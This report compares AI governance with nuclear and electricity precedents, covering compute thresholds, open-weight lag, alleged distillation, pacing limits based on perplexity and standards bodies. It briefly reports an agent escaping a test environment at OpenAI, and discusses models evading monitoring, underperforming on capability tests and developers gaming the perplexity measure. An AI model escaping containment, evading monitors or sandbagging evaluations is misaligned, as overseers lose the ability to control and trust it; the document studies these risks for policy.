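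Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that compute is still an important foundation for AI research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even if its training runs are small, a company also needs chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms and to serve its customers. A country without enough chips could still train a particular model, but it would find improvements more slowly and could run fewer copies.

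Anthropic has also lowered the legal threshold it recommends. McCandlish said the company once treated 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, IT之家 reported. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of gains. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what a model can do as well as how much compute it took to train.

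### How models and methods spread

Developers who lack a frontier model can learn how to build one from published research, such as the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They can also download a finished model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index of general capability, according to Epoch AI, a research group. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

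These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. But even ten months is very short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

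Horowitz and Kahn conclude that if open models that lag slightly behind are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states have much less reason to stockpile the chips that an export cartel would withhold. This is the third way a cartel can fail, in which outsiders manage without its product. The argument applies less to a state that wants to overtake the leader, since a follower's model is by definition not good enough for that.

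Distillation doesn't even require access to the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, three American security agencies, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies made millions of requests to these models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. On this account, DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models.

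Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The advisory accepts that distillation can be legitimate, and objects to its scale and to breaches of the American companies' terms. Some of the advisory's details also look careless. It says that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

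If the central accusation is right, distillation weakens chip controls, because learning from a stronger model's answers lets a developer skip much of the compute and research that went into that model. But it also makes Chinese companies dependent on answers that American companies can try to cut off. And a developer that only distils has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model first.

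### Why publishing the physics did not spread the bomb

Knowledge about nuclear weapons spread too. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project that explained the physics and the main ways of making fissile material. It left out the design of the bomb, but others could work that out. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, an American weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts judged workable.

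They had no plutonium, so they did not have a bomb. This is why control of fissile material could succeed after secrecy had failed, and it is the best historical evidence for Horowitz and Kahn's distinction. Someone with a bomb's blueprint still needs fissile material to build the bomb, but a copy of a model's weights is the model itself. Whoever copies the weights skips the training run, the step that chip controls are best at preventing.

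A copied model still needs chips to run. Patel made this point to Huang, arguing that a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand. Chip controls can limit how widely a rival uses a copied model, but they do little against someone who needs only one copy, such as a terrorist looking for help with a virus.

Companies can also keep the weights to themselves, and some now delay releasing their models. According to Patel, Anthropic held back Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, for about a month while it gave American companies access so that they could repair their systems. This kind of secrecy protects the finished product, which the Smyth Report never put at risk. But it is expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access, and selling access makes distillation possible.

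### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but doubts that anyone can keep dangerous capabilities from them indefinitely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

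She distinguishes between two aims. One is to limit who can build the most advanced models, which today takes enormous numbers of chips. Export controls and the kind of verification Baker describes could help with that. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, away from everyone who might misuse it. Chip controls eventually fail at this, even if they work at first, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose plan she criticises, want chip controls to achieve the second aim.

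Her alternative starts from what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. Governments and companies should use this time to strengthen defences. She suggests helping power companies and other essential services secure their networks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Better forecasts would start the buffer earlier, and delaying the release of open models would extend it. She therefore supports some non-proliferation to gain time.

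The measured lag of open models suggests that this buffer lasts four to ten months. That may be enough time to repair known flaws in widely used software, as Anthropic's month with Mythos was meant to allow, but it is not enough to develop a universal flu vaccine or replace the old computers that run a power grid. Forecasts can add time, but only if governments act on them before anyone has demonstrated the danger. Toner admits that the buffers could prove too short if AI advances very quickly, and she does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

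## No single test event, and electricity as the alternative comparison

Almost everyone outside the Manhattan Project learned of the atomic bomb on one day, 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima. AI has had no such day, which critics of the nuclear comparison count as another difference. Many of them prefer to compare AI with electricity, which also arrived gradually.

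### What Trinity and Hiroshima settled

The Trinity test proved to the bomb's builders that it worked, and the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone else what it did to a city. The NPT's drafters could also use a nuclear explosion as a clear dividing line between states with the bomb and states without it.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the shared evidence of danger briefly made radical plans respectable. In March 1946 a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. It proposed a plan that nobody matched for any other weapon in the 1940s. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

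The opening lasted less than a year. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a tougher version in June 1946. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much. The Soviet counterproposal would have made the Americans destroy their bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several obstacles could have made the talks fail. By the end of 1949 the United States had more than 100 bombs and the Soviet Union had tested its first.

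Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. History gives some support to that hope. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to seek international control in 1944, a year before the first nuclear explosion. After Hiroshima, states took 12 years to found the IAEA and 25 to bring the NPT into force. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the brief enthusiasm for international control in 1946 partly to other causes, including the recent war and the prestige of the scientists. A disaster may help bold proposals get a hearing, but the proposals of 1946 did not lead to an agreement.

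A danger can be worth preparing for without a test event. People have taken nuclear winter seriously, for example, even though scientists know of it only from models. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The CISAC essay recommends nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than a nuclear attack, because AI disrupts connected systems in slow and uncertain ways, such as by spreading disinformation.

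### Binary and continuous value

Horowitz and Kahn's third difference is that nuclear weapons have binary value: "you either have them or you don't." Even the crudest bomb transforms how other states treat its owner. They group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity supplies, whose value depends on how good they are.

Nuclear weapons have not always had a clear test event either. Trinity tested a plutonium design. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a simpler mechanism, which fired one piece of uranium into another. Its designers were so sure it would work, and had so little uranium to spare, that they did not test the full weapon before it was used on the city. South Africa later built six uranium bombs and dismantled them without any acknowledged test. Israel has never acknowledged an arsenal, though experts widely believe it has had one since the late 1960s.

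States also respond to progress towards a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much a single weapon matters, but Iran had no weapon. The attackers were worried about how close Iran was to getting one, which is a matter of degree.

Beyond the first bomb, more weapons help up to a point. A state with a few bombs that an enemy could destroy on the ground is less secure than one that could still retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate in this way, whereas they see no obvious plateau for AI. This contrast is stronger than the one between binary and continuous value, and it makes an AI treaty look harder, because a state with good AI may keep gaining from better AI, while a superpower that could already destroy its rival lost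 little by agreeing to cap its warheads.

If AI's value does rise gradually, the argument for a crash programme is weaker because there is no single point to reach first. A government that spent heavily to get ahead would gain a lead of some months over rivals who had most of the same benefits. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This exception is important because people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are usually thinking of AGI or superintelligence.

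If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage without a breakthrough, and no single day would mark the point when rivals could no longer catch up.

### How companies judge AI thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

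Nobody outside the company could have detected that moment. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in August 1949, an American aircraft picked up the radioactive dust within a week.

Judging by expectation has the advantage that a warning can come before the harm. Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project in 1941 based on what physicists expected. But judging AI this way leaves the decision to a company with interests on both sides. Announcing rapid progress attracts investors, while crossing a safety threshold can bring costly restrictions. Using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's core business plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this plan.

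OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a number that companies could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(*p*) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

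If a text has two tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

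Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman backed the idea as a way to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

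Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, even though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

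Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

The perplexity formula shows how the test could be gamed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch that trick but could miss subtler ones. By contrast, a state can hide plutonium from an inspector but can't change how much it weighs.

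Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limits, with a competent third party to judge compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could advance quickly once someone relaxed or broke the rule. Kaplan suggests also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers themselves, but a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests too, so honest auditors would be just as necessary.

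### What electricity did to armies

The most developed case for comparing AI with electricity is by Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023). They studied how electricity changed military power, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War, and use the results to support four propositions about general-purpose technologies:

1. Armed forces use them in many ways, and weapons are only a small part of the effect.
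2. They make industry more productive, so a country can produce more arms.
3. Their largest effects come decades after the key inventions.
4. They favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

People at the time expected electric superweapons. In 1896, a magazine predicted that rays of destruction would revolutionise war. Armies and navies instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and better ways to aim guns. Adoption was slow, partly because organisations resisted it. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board.

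The evidence for the fourth proposition comes from comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and had good electric mines, but Russia lacked a strong electrical industry and imported vital components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

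Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the gap. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few other uses. Russia did much better with them. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there during the war. The test is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German engines, itself an industrial weakness. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that the theory rests on one detailed case.

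If Ding and Dafoe are right, copying a model helps a state less than it might seem. They don't consider an army electrified because it has bought one dynamo. By the same reasoning, downloading a model's weights does not give a state the engineers, data centres and habits it needs to use AI widely. Horowitz had suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them, but Ding and Dafoe think it could widen those gaps. Their account also weakens the case for a crash programme, because they think a broad supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more than a few brilliant researchers in one project.

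### How slowly will AI spread?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the delay by separating three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is when people and organisations start to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention does not mean rapid change in society.

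Factories are the standard example. Before electricity, a steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected every machine to the shaft. Early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. To do this, they had to redesign the factory. Ding and Dafoe say American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. They calculate that on the same timetable, AI's main military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear, though they note evidence that later technologies have spread faster.

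Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Businesses have since spent far more on AI. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Revenue doesn't measure how much work has changed, but growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a four-decade wait.

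*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that institutions may be slow to change but denies that this makes AI normal, because a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. Electricity powers tools that people direct, whereas AI can carry out a task from a brief instruction and write the tools that developers use to build more AI. The blogger says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

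Electric motors helped to make better generators too, but engineers still had to design them. If AI takes over more of the designing, the slowest of the three stages matters much less. An AI company that uses its own model for research, or a criminal who wants help with one attack, does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from electricity. Their comparison is a good guide to how AI will change economies and armies, but it gives little reason to expect the worst harms to arrive as slowly as the benefits.

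### Two agreements that leave the technology alone

Critics who reject the IAEA as a model suggest agreements that regulate how states behave or what standards they meet. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, banned them from aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks, and required advance notice of activities that could endanger shipping. Neither side had to give up any ships, and Klyman and Piliero think this made the agreement durable, since new kinds of ship did not make it obsolete.

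An AI version could require the two leading powers to warn each other about dangerous incidents, or about the start of a large training run. That could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not limit who builds advanced AI or how capable it becomes. It would also be harder to apply than the original agreement, under which captains could see when another ship came too close and obeyed their governments. Training runs aren't visible in that way, and a private company would have to report one only if its own country's law required it. As compute needs drop, more of the runs that matter would also fall below any fixed reporting threshold.

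The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies that Horowitz and Kahn prefer as models, is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. It sets standards for things like pilot licences, aircraft safety and accident investigations, and national governments enforce them. The organization can't ground an aircraft, but countries can refuse to recognise licences and safety certificates that fall short of its standards, so airlines that want to fly abroad have a strong reason to comply.

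Between the 1920s and 1945, some people who feared that bombers would destroy civilisation proposed international control of aviation, much as the Baruch Plan later did for atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this perhaps the next best parallel to nuclear control. At the 1944 conference that created the International Civil Aviation Organization, Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes. The other countries rejected this and settled for common standards.

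A similar body for AI could agree on how to test models, make companies report accidents, and let countries accept each other's safety certificates. That would suit AI in medicine or banking, where a known company sells a product and wants access to foreign markets. It would probably leave out military AI, as the aviation treaty leaves out military aircraft. It would also have little control over an open-weight model, which has no operator to license and needs no permission to enter a country. Aviation standards have improved largely because investigators study each crash, a method that works only for accidents small enough to learn from.
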